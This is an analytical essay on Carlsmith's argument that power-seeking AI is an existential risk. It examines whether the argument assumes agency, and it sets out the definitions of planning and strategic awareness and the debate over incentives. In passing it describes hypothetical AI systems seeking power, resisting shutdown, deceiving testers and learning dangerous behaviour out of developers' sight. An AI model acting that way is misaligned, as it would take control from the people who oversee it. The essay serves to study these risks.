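# Agentic Planning as a Separate Premise in Arguments for Power-Seeking AI Risk

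## The argument from power-seeking AI and the charge that it assumes agency

According to the argument from power-seeking AI, people may one day build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that pursue objectives, find that power over human beings helps with those objectives, and take that power permanently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised a version of this argument in a 2014 book. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave a more explicit version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He divided the argument into six premises, assigned a probability to each and multiplied the probabilities together.

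Some critics suspect that arguments for power-seeking AI risk assume agency without defending it (the "smuggling charge"). These arguments attribute the danger to agents, systems that pursue goals. On the critics' reading, the defenders never show that advanced AI will consist of agents. They instead define intelligence as success at pursuing goals, so every very intelligent system counts as pursuing goals before anyone has looked at how it works.

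### Agents and tools

An agent, in the loose sense Carlsmith starts from, pursues objectives and lets a model of the world guide it. His example is a person who wants to travel to New York. She buys a flight, double-checks when it leaves and wakes up early to pack, and each step makes sense only in the light of what she wants and what she believes about airports. A tool takes an input, returns an output and stops there. A program that translates a letter, or sorts X-ray images into two piles, may do the job better than any person alive, and nothing in the job requires it to represent what happens to the letter or the patient afterwards. (The form of the output doesn't settle the matter. A program that only answers questions could still plan its answers with some end in view.)

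According to *Bounded Alignment* (2025), AI research has wavered since its inception between building tools for human goals and creating autonomous entities with goals of their own, and most work in the field tacitly assumes that the aim is to build tools.

Both kinds of system can do harm. The damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown may be terrible, but Carlsmith calls it passive. Fallout is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to resist cleanup or to spread. An agent that seeks power would try to do both, and in the cases that worry him it would be more intelligent than the people who want to stop it. Pathogens and computer viruses are a little closer to such an agent because they spread themselves, though he thinks they too lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence.

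A system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't resist being switched off. People therefore have a fair chance to notice the problem, contain it and repair it before it grows very large. For this reason, Carlsmith finds it much harder to see how such a system could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

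He also separates power-seeking from incompetence. If an AI system loses money trading shares because it misjudged a price, its forecast was wrong but its objective was fine. He reserves "misaligned" for unintended behaviour that comes from a system's objectives. He compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, and incompetence to an employee giving a bad presentation. A misaligned system may be very good at what it does, which is why it is a concern.

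All of this depends on the system being an agent. If it isn't one, it is a very capable machine that may break, which is a serious but familiar engineering problem. So it matters how the argument introduces the premise of agency.

### The smuggling charge, step by step

The reasoning that critics object to has three steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals.
2. A more intelligent system is therefore a better pursuer of goals.
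3. A pursuer of goals wants power, because power helps with almost any goal.

Step 3 is a rough form of instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different objectives will tend to seek power. It may be false, but it is a claim about how agents behave, and people can debate it as one. Step 2, by contrast, follows from how intelligence is defined, so nobody has to examine an AI system to reach it. If intelligence instead meant skill at predicting, deducing, remembering and explaining, a more intelligent system would be better at those things, but whether it pursued anything at all would be an open question. Step 2 would then no longer follow, even though the AI systems themselves were the same.

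The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) devised that definition in *Universal Intelligence* to measure intelligence in any machine, not to make AI sound frightening. It reads, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) recounts that they had collected and examined more than 70 other definitions. Theirs condenses ten that psychologists had given for human intelligence, which share some features: an individual deals with an environment, learns from it, and succeeds or profits. Success implies a goal, so Legg and Hutter included goals in their definition. But humans already have goals, so psychologists describing them don't need to ask whether intelligence could exist without any.

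Legg and Hutter allow that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" with no objective to apply its intelligence to. They set this case aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequence. That is a good reason for someone designing a test to include goals in the definition of intelligence, but it is not evidence that future machines will have goals.

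Their "agent" can also be much simpler than the traveller to New York. It is a function that takes the history of signals so far and returns the next action. The goal comes from outside, as a reward signal between 0 and 1 that measures how good the agent's current situation is. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins fall, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one every time. A program that always prints "1" therefore plays this game as well as anyone can, but it would be strange to say that it wants the coins. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that their framework describes the roles of agent and environment and leaves open how either of them works.

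A defender could answer that the coin program would fail at nearly everything else. To score well across a wide range of environments, a system has to learn quickly and adapt, and perhaps that requires planning. This may well be right, but it is a claim about what good performance requires, and it needs its own evidence.

A second gap remains even for someone who accepts the definition. *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence* distinguishes an agent that can achieve its own goals from one that can achieve goals in general. Legg and Hutter's measure concerns the general ability. A contractor may be able to build any house a client asks for without always building one. Step 3 needs a system that is actually pursuing a goal, but the definition describes a system that could pursue whatever goal it received.

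### Who has pressed the charge

The best-known complaint comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He attributes the fear of AI to "a confusion of intelligence with motivation". He argues that human reasoning comes with a desire to dominate rivals because natural selection is competitive, and that a system designed by engineers might have no such desire. It could be like the shmoos in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made much the same case a year later in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, writing that intelligence does not produce a drive for domination any more than horns do.

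These objections resemble the smuggling charge but are not quite the same, because all three men accept step 1. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and Zador and LeCun define it as acquiring and using knowledge and skills in pursuit of one. They deny that intelligence brings any particular goal, such as ruling the world. A defender of the risk argument can agree without giving up the argument, since step 3 requires only that power be useful for whatever goal the system has, including a harmless one that people gave it.

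Pinker does consider that version. He imagines an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam, which floods a town because nobody mentioned the town. He answers that a system clever enough to be dangerous would not make this mistake, since weighing conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker intends are part of intelligence. He thus derives safety from a definition of intelligence, much as the power-seeking argument is accused of deriving danger from one by smuggling in agency.

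The engineer K. Eric Drexler raises the prior question of why the system should pursue anything. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) complains that studies of superintelligence typically assume something that plays the part of a mind in a rational agent, an abstraction taken from an idealised model of human decision makers. He had put it more plainly in a 2018 EA Global talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*. The intelligent systems we knew were people, he argued, so theorists abstracted heavily from people and ended up with rational agents, whereas actual AI systems came out of research and development and performed tasks with bounded time and resources. Drexler objects to a habitual picture more than to a definition, but his complaint is the same in substance, that the argument assumes an agent from the start.

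The closest objection in the philosophy journals is that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, take the standard argument to need the claims that AI may reach a superintelligent level at which humans lose control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They argue that the first claim requires a notion of general intelligence and the second a notion of instrumental intelligence, which makes the argument invalid. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* raises a similar doubt about "goal-directedness", since the kind that economic pressure favours may not be the kind that comes with a zealous drive to control everything.

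### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith lists agency separately from capability. His argument is about what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capability (they beat the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power), agentic planning (they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives) and strategic awareness (their models of the world are good enough to represent the effects of gaining power). All six premises concern the period before 2070, a date he chose because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. The table gives his 2021 credence in each premise, meaning his degree of belief as a probability, and the last column gives the running product.

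| Premise | Claim | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
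| High-impact failures | Some APS systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until practically all of humanity has lost power permanently | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Every credence after the first is a conditional probability, the probability of a claim on the assumption that the earlier claims are true. Suppose the chance of rain on Saturday is 50 per cent, and that if it rains the organisers will call off a match with probability 80 per cent. The chance of rain and no match is 50 per cent of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent. The organisers may hardly ever call off a match in dry weather, so the overall chance of a cancellation could be far below 80 per cent, but that lower figure would be the wrong one to multiply by. In symbols, with a bar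 for "given that":

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The rule extends to any number of claims, and they don't have to be independent. Carlsmith's 80 per cent is therefore his credence in the incentives premise given that APS systems are feasible.

Each of the later figures assumes that the earlier premises hold. The 40 per cent for disempowerment applies to a world where AI systems have already done damage on the scale of about six Hurricane Katrinas while seeking power, and even there Carlsmith thinks humanity might well recover control. He puts alignment difficulty at only 40 per cent partly because he expects ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before release, unless the systems deceive their testers. He puts high-impact failures at 65 per cent because he expects less careful developers to take the risk and others to feel pressure to follow.

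The product is about 5 per cent, which Carlsmith asks readers to hold very lightly. He notes that people may set the later premises too low because they find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier ones have come true. Anyone reluctant to go near 100 per cent on any single claim will also get a smaller total by adding claims. He would raise the total by a percentage point or two because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, for instance if someone built APS systems out of scientific curiosity despite having no strong incentive. When he used low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises, so the breakdown in the table remains that of 2021.

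Carlsmith includes agency in the definition of an APS system and does not make it one of his six premises. Doubt about agency therefore bears partly on the timelines premise, since systems that plan might be harder to build than systems that don't, and partly on the incentives premise, since people might get what they want from AI without the planning. It is unclear whether listing agentic planning apart from capability answers the charge that the argument assumes agency, or only moves the assumption from one definition into another. If it is uncertain whether anyone will build such agents, it is also unclear how much of the 5 per cent estimate depends on their doing so.

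## How the report defines intelligence, capability, planning and strategic awareness

Carlsmith uses "intelligence" to mean the "loose cluster of abilities" that lets humans plan, learn, communicate, deduce, remember, explain, imagine, experiment and cooperate in ways that other animals can't. He thinks these abilities largely explain why no other species has built anything like Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider or the Bingham Canyon Mine, a vast open-pit copper mine in Utah. He adds that very little will depend on the term.

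In footnote 7 he defines a system "more intelligent than humans" as one that is better than people at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. He doesn't mean a broader notion such as "optimization power" (roughly, the power to steer the world towards preferred outcomes), "solving problems" or "achieving objectives", which rules out the kind of definition Legg and Hutter gave. Intelligence in his sense has many dimensions, but he thinks people can still compare systems by it, much as they can prefer a mansion to a shack although houses differ in many ways. He invites anyone who dislikes the word to substitute the list of abilities.

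If a reader makes this substitution in the reasoning that the critics object to, the definition of intelligence in step 1 changes from the ability to achieve goals to skill at learning, deducing, remembering and so on. Step 2 then no longer establishes that a more intelligent system is better at pursuing goals, only that it is better at learning, deducing and remembering. Because step 3 is about what pursuers of goals want, reaching it requires a separate premise that AI systems will be agents, and a reason to believe it. Carlsmith does introduce agency separately. After discussing intelligence, he writes that humans can *also* be agentic, and that people will probably be able to create agents that rival them "if we so choose".

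The charge also fails for a reason unrelated to the footnote. The word "intelligence" doesn't occur in any of the six premises, except inside the abbreviation AI. The premises concern systems that beat the best humans at certain tasks, make plans and understand power. A reader who defines intelligence as the achievement of goals can keep that definition without changing the meaning of any premise. The word matters in the backdrop to the argument, where Carlsmith explains why anyone might worry. He thinks that building agents much more intelligent than humans is playing with fire, and even there he treats being an agent and being intelligent as separate properties.

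Carlsmith seems to have taken this care on purpose. He names Pinker, Drexler, and Zador and LeCun among the people whose objections he wants to take into account. He also says he is trying not to rely on models of "utility function maximization", in which an agent scores every outcome and picks the action with the highest expected score.

### Advanced capability

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when performed at an advanced level. Carlsmith has in mind scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and manipulation, and business, military and political strategy. Many smaller systems working together can also count, provided that they automate the tasks almost fully.

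The condition is meant to pick out systems whose power-seeking, if it occurred, would be worth taking seriously. Carlsmith's March 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, describes the condition as being powerful enough to be dangerous if something goes wrong.

Carlsmith's threshold for advanced capability is lower than several better-known ones. Bostrom's "superintelligence" greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain, whereas a system with advanced capability might be excellent at hacking and bad at poetry. Carlsmith deliberately leans towards including weaker systems, some of which might not threaten anyone even in large numbers. He knows of no threshold that includes every dangerous system and excludes every harmless one. He admits that the condition is imprecise, because the tasks that bring power change as technology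 and society change. If he had to make it precise, he would favour a level of automation at which machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, but he doesn't think the danger requires that much.

Advanced capability is defined by results, so it doesn't matter whether a system gets them by planning, by recognising patterns or by some method nobody has thought of. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence also doesn't depend on how a system works inside, but it scores success at goals, so goals are part of it from the start. A system can do a task better than people without having goals. A pocket calculator, for example, has no goals and beats the best humans at long division. Long division no longer brings anyone much power, but a critic can at least ask whether some of the tasks that do bring power can also be done without goals.

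### Agentic planning

A system engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make plans for achieving its objectives, and then carries them out. Carlsmith doesn't think this is very different from plain agency. He prefers to speak of planning because people readily say that a microwave is "trying" to warm their food, but are less tempted to say that it is "planning" to.

His model for this is a familiar kind of human thinking, such as planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down. He breaks it into two parts:

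- The system uses a model of the world that represents how its possible actions lead to outcomes.
- It uses that model to select actions whose outcomes rate highly by certain criteria, and these criteria are its objectives.

The person with the tree knows it will fall towards the notch. She wants to fell it without hitting the garden shed, so she cuts the notch on the side away from the shed. Where she cuts depends on both her belief about how the tree will fall and her desire to protect the shed.

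Some algorithms carry out the two parts literally, by searching through possible sequences of actions and scoring each one, or by reasoning backwards from a desired end state to the present. People disagree about whether human brains do anything similar. Carlsmith doesn't try to settle this. He relies on humans doing something "close enough" to justify predicting their behaviour, at least sometimes, as if they did. He holds AI systems to the same standard, so a system can be an agentic planner whatever algorithm it runs and however it stores information. He then writes as though such systems do use models to choose plans, because he thinks any remaining difference wouldn't change the predictions.

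A thermostat does not meet this standard, even though people can predict it quite well by supposing that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees. If someone puts a lit candle under it, the thermostat switches the heating off and the room goes cold. A person who wanted a warm room, and who knew what candles do, would move the candle. The thermostat has no model of the room that includes candles, so the prediction that it will do whatever keeps the room warm fails when something unusual happens.

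Carlsmith treats likeness to human planning as a matter of degree, which depends among other things on how sophisticated and flexible the models and plans are. Asking whether a behaviour is "just" a set of simple rules doesn't help much because, as he points out, all complex thinking consists of a great many simple steps. This is true even of planning a journey, which doesn't look like a reflex the way pulling a hand away from a hot stove does.

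He also lists many things he is not assuming, including much of what people tend to imagine when they hear the word "agent". The objectives don't have to exist inside the system as an explicit mathematical function, and it needn't be useful to think of the system as maximising expected utility. The objectives can be complicated, can concern only the short term and can change with the circumstances. The system may plan only when someone gives it a task, with no continuing objectives in between, and it may plan only to choose a single action. It needn't be able to modify itself or go on learning. A system that can only answer questions can still qualify, as can one whose plans are about how to allocate its own computation. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a system plans at all.

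Several items on this list are partly replies to Drexler, who had contrasted rational agents with AI systems that perform bounded tasks. Suppose a company hires out an AI service that accepts a task, plans how to do it, delivers the result and then sits idle. For Carlsmith this is an agentic planner while it works on the task. He also allows that a number of components, none of which plans, could together make up a system that does. So it isn't enough for a critic to show that future AI will come as services or in parts, because he could accept that and still call the systems planners. (Whether such an undemanding kind of planning would lead a system to seek power is a further matter.)

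The table sorts his examples. He was writing in 2021, before the AI agents now in use.

| System | Agentic planner? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero, a program that plays chess, Go, shogi and Atari games | Yes | It learns a model of the game and uses it to plan its future actions |
| AlphaGo and AlphaZero, earlier board-game programs | Yes | They choose moves by looking ahead through possible continuations |
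| Various self-driving cars | Yes, as far as he understands them | They plan a route and predict what will happen on the road over the next moments |
| Thermostats, bottle caps, forest fires, balls rolling downhill, robots twitching at random | No | They do nothing close enough to planning with a model |
| AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft | Unclear in 2021 | It carries out complex strategies over long periods, but may not represent their long-term consequences |
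| GPT-3, a model trained to predict human text | Unclear in 2021 | A system like it could plan while it produces text, and the text alone needn't reveal this |
| A text generator that writes a business plan on request | No, if that is all it does | It produces a plan without choosing its output in order to promote an objective |

The forest fire and the bottle cap are serious examples. A forest fire tends to end in a burnt forest from many different starting points. A definition that identified agents by how reliably they bring something about might have to include fires, and some proposed definitions do. Carlsmith's definition excludes them because a fire doesn't represent the forest. It would also exclude the program that always guesses one head in Legg and Hutter's coin game, because the program doesn't represent the coins.

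The business plan is the subtlest case because the output is itself a plan. A text generator might write one good enough to make a reader rich, but it may have produced those sentences only because similar ones tend to follow similar requests. In that case it would not be trying to make money. It would count as a planner if it had chosen its words in order to bring something about. So nobody can settle whether it is a planner by reading the output, however good the plan is.

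### Strategic awareness

An agentic planner has strategic awareness if the models it plans with are broad, informed and sophisticated enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment. According to Carlsmith, such a system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would follow if it gained extra computing power or resisted being switched off, and it would use the same models to plan. He grants that strategic awareness comes in degrees.

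AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board. It can work out what happens if it loses a group of stones, but it can't represent someone unplugging the computer. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars lack strategic awareness too, though he says he hasn't investigated them. As he understands it, they combine a route planner, which has a rather poor model of the world, with short-term predictions of what will happen on the road.

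A system like GPT-3 might learn a great deal from its training text about computing power and about how people switch machines off, but it would lack strategic awareness unless it used that knowledge in making plans. Carlsmith needs planning and strategic awareness together because instrumental convergence is plausible for systems that choose actions for their outcomes and can see that power would help, and a planner that can't represent power has no reason to seek it.

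### Removing one property at a time

If advanced capability by definition included agentic planning and strategic awareness, describing a capable system that lacked either one would be a contradiction, like describing a married bachelor. One can test this by leaving out each property in turn and checking whether the description still makes sense.

Advanced capability is the easiest of the three properties to imagine missing while the others are present, because most people lack it. An ordinary adult makes plans and knows roughly what money and authority are good for, but doesn't outperform the best humans at hacking, research or political strategy. An AI system could likewise run errands competently and understand quite well what would happen if its operators turned it off, without being better than the experts at anything that matters. It wouldn't be an APS system, but it could still behave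 worryingly, and Carlsmith agreed in the discussion after his talk that systems below the human level could give some warning of later problems.

A system could have advanced capability and plan without having strategic awareness. Suppose a program designs turbine blades better than the best engineers do, using an excellent model of heat, metal and airflow to search through thousands of shapes for one that meets its criteria. The program plans, and it has advanced capability because engineering is on Carlsmith's list of tasks that bring power. But it lacks strategic awareness because its model doesn't include people or the computer it runs on, which they could switch off.

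The description makes somewhat less sense if the program plans election campaigns. Elections decide who gains power, so a good model of one has to represent what happens when somebody gains it. The program might still represent the candidates in full detail without representing itself, and then it couldn't answer a question about its own shutdown. So the description isn't contradictory, but the gap it relies on is much narrower than in the turbine blade case.

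Agentic planning is awkward to treat separately because Carlsmith's definition allows only agentic planners to have strategic awareness. A system with advanced capability and strategic awareness but no agentic planning is therefore impossible by definition. This problem comes from the wording, and it is easy to avoid by imagining a system that knows as much about power as a well-informed person and beats the best humans at some task that brings power, but doesn't plan.

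Engineers could train a program to write persuasive letters, using millions of past letters and the replies they received. Given a description of a reader, the program would write the kind of letter that such readers have tended to find convincing. It would do this without comparing possible letters or representing what the reader will do once convinced. I see no contradiction in supposing that it could still be more persuasive than any human writer, and that it could also answer questions about power if its training text covered politics.

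That description could easily stop being accurate, though. Suppose the engineers add a stage in which the program drafts twenty letters, predicts how the reader will respond to each, and sends the one with the best predicted response. The program now has a model that links its outputs to outcomes, and it selects among outputs by a criterion. This is a modest case of agentic planning in Carlsmith's sense, but a customer who bought the letters would probably never notice the difference.

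Passing this test shows only that the properties are different, and different properties may still always occur together. On a flat surface, for example, every triangle with three equal sides also has three equal angles, and vice versa. Perhaps every system that beats the best humans at scientific research will turn out to plan. But geometers had to prove the result about triangles, and someone who believes the equivalent about AI would have to argue for it. The smuggling charge is that the defenders skip that argument, which these definitions leave room for.

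### Where agency may still enter early

Planning is the first item on Carlsmith's list of the abilities that make up intelligence, so a more intelligent system is, among other things, a better planner. If planners are agents, the objection that agency is built into the definition of intelligence seems to apply again, on a smaller scale.

Part of the answer is that being good at planning can mean two things. A text generator that writes superb business plans is better at planning than most people in one ordinary sense, but Carlsmith says explicitly that this doesn't make it an agentic planner. A simpler answer is to remove planning from the list of abilities that define intelligence. The remaining abilities, such as learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, are still recognisably intelligence, and the six premises don't change because they name agentic planning separately.

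Leaving agency out weakens the backdrop to the argument somewhat. When Carlsmith showed his audience pictures of Tokyo and a man on the moon, he stressed that humans had done these things on purpose, in pursuit of their goals. These achievements are therefore evidence of what intelligence and agency can do together, but only weak evidence of what the same cognitive abilities would do in a system without goals.

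The tasks that bring power are a more serious problem, because strategy is one of them. To automate business strategy almost fully, a system would have to work out where different courses of action lead and choose one that serves the company's goals, which is very nearly the definition of agentic planning. Splitting up the work doesn't avoid the problem, as one of Carlsmith's own examples suggests. He imagines automating a chief executive's long-term planning with separate systems. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into smaller tasks. None of them is trying to raise the company's earnings, but he says the combination does exhibit agentic planning and strategic awareness, because somebody designed it to do that job. The combination is the relevant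 unit, since a collection of systems can have advanced capability. So for strategy at least, advanced capability seems to involve agentic planning.

How much this matters depends on how many of the tasks are like strategy. A system needs to excel at only some of them, and the letter-writing program and its equivalents in hacking or research might do so without planning. A system might also avoid planning in strategy itself if a person stays in charge of the decisions. But if the person's choices really shape the result, the system hasn't fully automated the task and may not have advanced capability in strategy at all. The argument would not cover a company where a person makes the decisions with help from an AI adviser, however much power the adviser brought the company.

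Strategy may also require less planning than it seems to. Carlsmith thinks people have a poor record when they infer that AI systems will need some ability for a task because humans use it. StarCraft, for example, might have seemed to require high-level planning, and he couldn't tell whether AlphaStar did any. But his own definition of planning leaves less room for strategy without planning than it first appears. If a system kept finding good strategies in situations unlike any it had met before, observers would have good reason to predict its behaviour as they would a planner's, and that would bring it close to meeting his definition.

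Carlsmith evidently doesn't think that advanced capability includes planning by definition, because he treats the link between them as an open question. He assumes there will be strong incentives to automate advanced capabilities, then asks whether people will do it with strategically aware planners or in some other way. He allows that all or most of the tasks involved might not need planning. His credence in the incentives premise is 80 per cent, and if advanced capability included planning by definition, much of the remaining 20 per cent of doubt would have no basis. In the talk, too, Carlsmith said it was possible that AI wouldn't consist of agents in the relevant sense, though he thought it probably would.

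The simple form of the smuggling charge therefore fails against his report. He doesn't derive goals from a definition of intelligence, and a critic who doubts that advanced AI will be agentic can accept all his definitions and give the incentives premise a low probability. Agentic planning is part of the definition of an APS system, but the definition doesn't imply that any such system will exist. Support for that claim has to come from the timelines and incentives premises, which can be false.

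The critics do have a smaller point, which is that people can apply Carlsmith's definition of "advanced capability" correctly and still picture very different systems. Someone who pictures a machine that out-plans generals and chief executives is already picturing an agentic planner, and will find the incentives premise almost obvious. Someone who pictures a machine that predicts chemical reactions or finds flaws in software will find the premise an open question. Two people could therefore give it quite different probabilities when they differ only in which tasks they had in mind.

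## The case that agentic systems will be built

Carlsmith's definitions leave open whether anyone will build an agentic planner, so he has to argue that people will want to. He makes this case mainly under the incentives premise, which he gives a probability of 80 per cent. He takes for granted that there are incentives to automate advanced capabilities, and is unsure only whether people will want to use APS systems to do it.

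The premise requires strategic awareness, which the phrase "AI agent" doesn't suggest, so a program that planned delivery routes very well without it wouldn't count. The premise is still easier to satisfy than it sounds, because Carlsmith uses the word "incentive" very broadly.

### Flammable tables

Carlsmith explains what he means by "incentives" with an example. Suppose people will pay a lot of money for tables, and the only way, or the cheapest way, to make a table is to use flammable wood. He would then say that there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much, or more, for tables that don't burn.

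Planning could come with AI in the same way. Suppose a hospital wants a program to identify rare diseases and doesn't mind how it works. The job may require planning, since somebody has to decide which tests to order and in what sequence. If it doesn't, the cheapest way to get a good diagnostic program may still be to teach medicine to a general-purpose planner. Or the developer may try to build a pure pattern-recogniser, and the training process may produce a planner anyway. Carlsmith's "incentives" cover all of these cases, including the last, where neither the hospital nor the developer may know that the program plans.

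To refute the premise, a critic therefore has to show that tools will do the job about as well as agents for about the same price, and that developers will be able to prevent those tools from planning. Showing that customers would rather have tools isn't enough, because Carlsmith could agree. The customers in his example might also rather have fire-resistant tables.

The broad usage also affects what could change the forecast. A cheap method of building capable systems without planning would weaken the incentives premise insofar as the premise depends on cost, just as a cheap wood that doesn't burn would remove the incentive to make flammable tables even though buyers still wanted the same things. The method would make much less difference if the jobs themselves required planning. So it matters how strongly each of Carlsmith's three arguments, which he calls usefulness, available techniques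 and byproducts of sophistication, supports the premise.

### Usefulness

Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness. If APS systems were not uniquely useful for some of the tasks people want done, he would find that "a substantial source of comfort".

Carlsmith thinks that many valuable tasks involve pursuing a particular outcome in a complicated, unfamiliar environment, with few chances for trial and error. His examples include selling a profitable product, running a successful experiment and achieving a military goal, and smaller tasks within these, such as gathering information and allocating resources. Suppose a laboratory has twenty ideas and enough money to test three. Picking at random would probably waste the money, but with a model that predicts what each experiment would reveal, the laboratory can pick the three that would teach it most. Using a model to choose actions by their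 predicted outcomes is agentic planning as Carlsmith defines it, and he thinks AI systems that couldn't do this would be severely restricted.

His argument for strategic awareness is similar. A system that pursues business, military or political objectives has to understand its situation, deal with other agents and recognise its options, some of which are ways of gaining power. A military planning system, for example, would be of little use to a general staff if it didn't know what happens when one side captures a port.

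Carlsmith thinks planning would benefit even systems that only give advice, which might seem a safer alternative to systems that act directly in the world. A system that forecasts events, for example, might do better if it planned which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow. He also quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that people don't really want advice. Someone who asks a map service for directions would prefer to be at the destination without driving. Branwen allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

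The usefulness argument is weakest in its claim that these tasks seem to require planning. Planning seems necessary because humans do the tasks that way, and Carlsmith warns against this kind of inference. He gives other examples besides StarCraft. Someone might have predicted that writing complex code requires high-level planning, yet in 2021 it was unclear whether systems like GPT-3 did any. Someone might also have predicted that a car needs a broad understanding of its surroundings to drive itself, but the self-driving cars of the time had little. Squirrels bury nuts for the winter, which looks like foresight but may not involve much of it.

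But the failed predictions were about tasks that gave AI systems plenty to learn from. Programmers had already written an enormous amount of code for language models to learn from, and AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, could practise its game over and over. Carlsmith's case for planning is strongest where practice is scarce. In an exchange with a reviewer, he offered two deliberately extreme examples: arriving on an unfamiliar planet and building a working car from its materials before a deadline, and developing nanotechnology with fixed time and resources when nobody has done it before. Past experience would cover neither well. His warning therefore does more to weaken the claim that persuasion or routine hacking needs planning than the claim that original research does, since persuasion and hacking leave plenty of records to learn from. The premise could still be true, because it doesn't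 require planners to do most of the work in the economy.

### A reviewer who reaches 80 per cent by another route

Open Philanthropy asked several people to review the report, among them Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance. In Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he gives the incentives premise the same 80 per cent, but denies that systems that plan are inherently more useful than systems that don't. He argues that any useful behaviour can in principle come from learning alone. A version of AlphaGo with no ability to look ahead could match the standard version if it had enough games to learn from. Similarly, a chess program can learn to protect its queen without planning, from games in which it loses the queen.

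Carlsmith replied that he and Garfinkel meant different things by planning. Garfinkel roughly meant a way of improving a policy, the rule by which a system turns what it observes into actions, by learning from simulations instead of real-world experience. Carlsmith meant something a system does when it makes a decision. A system could learn entirely from real experience and end up with a policy that plans, just as a person may learn from years of travelling to plan journeys well. So even if learning can produce any behaviour, the resulting system may still be a planner in Carlsmith's sense.

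Carlsmith and Garfinkel also disagree about why planning matters for risk. Carlsmith emphasises it because a planner that understands power can notice that gaining power would help it achieve its goals. Garfinkel asked the report to say more about this, and his main suggestion was that planning could make dangerous behaviour harder to detect. If a system had to learn murder by trial and error, its early attempts would raise the alarm. A system that practises inside a simulation its developers can't read might change its behaviour a great deal before anyone noticed. He compares the trial-and-error learner to a Bond villain who has to learn to take over the world the way people learn to ride a bicycle, and whom somebody would presumably stop after the first few failed attempts.

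The disagreement over usefulness has little effect on the incentives premise. Garfinkel told Open Philanthropy that reaching a given level of performance without planning will often be dramatically less efficient, because real experience is hard to collect in many fields and nobody can write a good simulation by hand for each one. This gives developers a strong reason to let systems learn their own models and plan with them. This is the flammable-table sense of incentive, in which people build planners because the alternative is too inefficient. Of Carlsmith's three arguments, Garfinkel mainly finds the one about available techniques compelling.

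### Cheaper to build, or hard to keep out

Carlsmith's version of the argument from available techniques also starts from a shortage of data. Many useful tasks, perhaps most, have few examples to learn from, so developers might do better to build a system that learns new tasks from very little data than to automate each task separately. He can imagine that the best way to do this is to train planners with a broad understanding of the world, for instance by having many of them compete or cooperate in a shared environment, and then adapt them to particular jobs. He saw the same pattern in GPT-3, which its developers trained broadly before fine-tuning.

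Strategic awareness may be even harder to avoid by this route. Developers commonly give AI systems knowledge of the world by training them on vast amounts of internet text, which includes a great deal about governments, money, computers and off switches. A developer who wanted a system to know chemistry but not politics would have to filter the text very carefully. Carlsmith observes that this kind of training is badly suited to limiting what a system understands about its own situation.

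The argument from byproducts goes further, because it doesn't require anyone to choose planning. Carlsmith describes several ways planning or strategic awareness could arise without being intended. A system trained to predict text could, if it became sophisticated enough, begin to make and carry out plans internally, and its designers might be unable to tell. A system that learned one harmless fact might infer a strategically important one that no human expected. And specialised systems could interact in complicated, unforeseen ways and together begin to behave like an agent.

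He supports the first possibility by quoting the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who suggests that optimising anything hard enough may produce goal pursuit by default. Natural selection optimised only for reproduction, and eventually produced humans, who plan. Garfinkel told Open Philanthropy that this prediction is "almost certainly wrong" as a general claim. His counterexample is a feedforward network with frozen internal settings, in which signals pass once from input to output. He can't see how such a network could plan, however large it was or however long it was trained. Carlsmith thinks that even this kind of network could run simulations on its way to an output. Garfinkel is more open to planning in networks that feed their earlier states back in, since these can improve an answer by running for longer.

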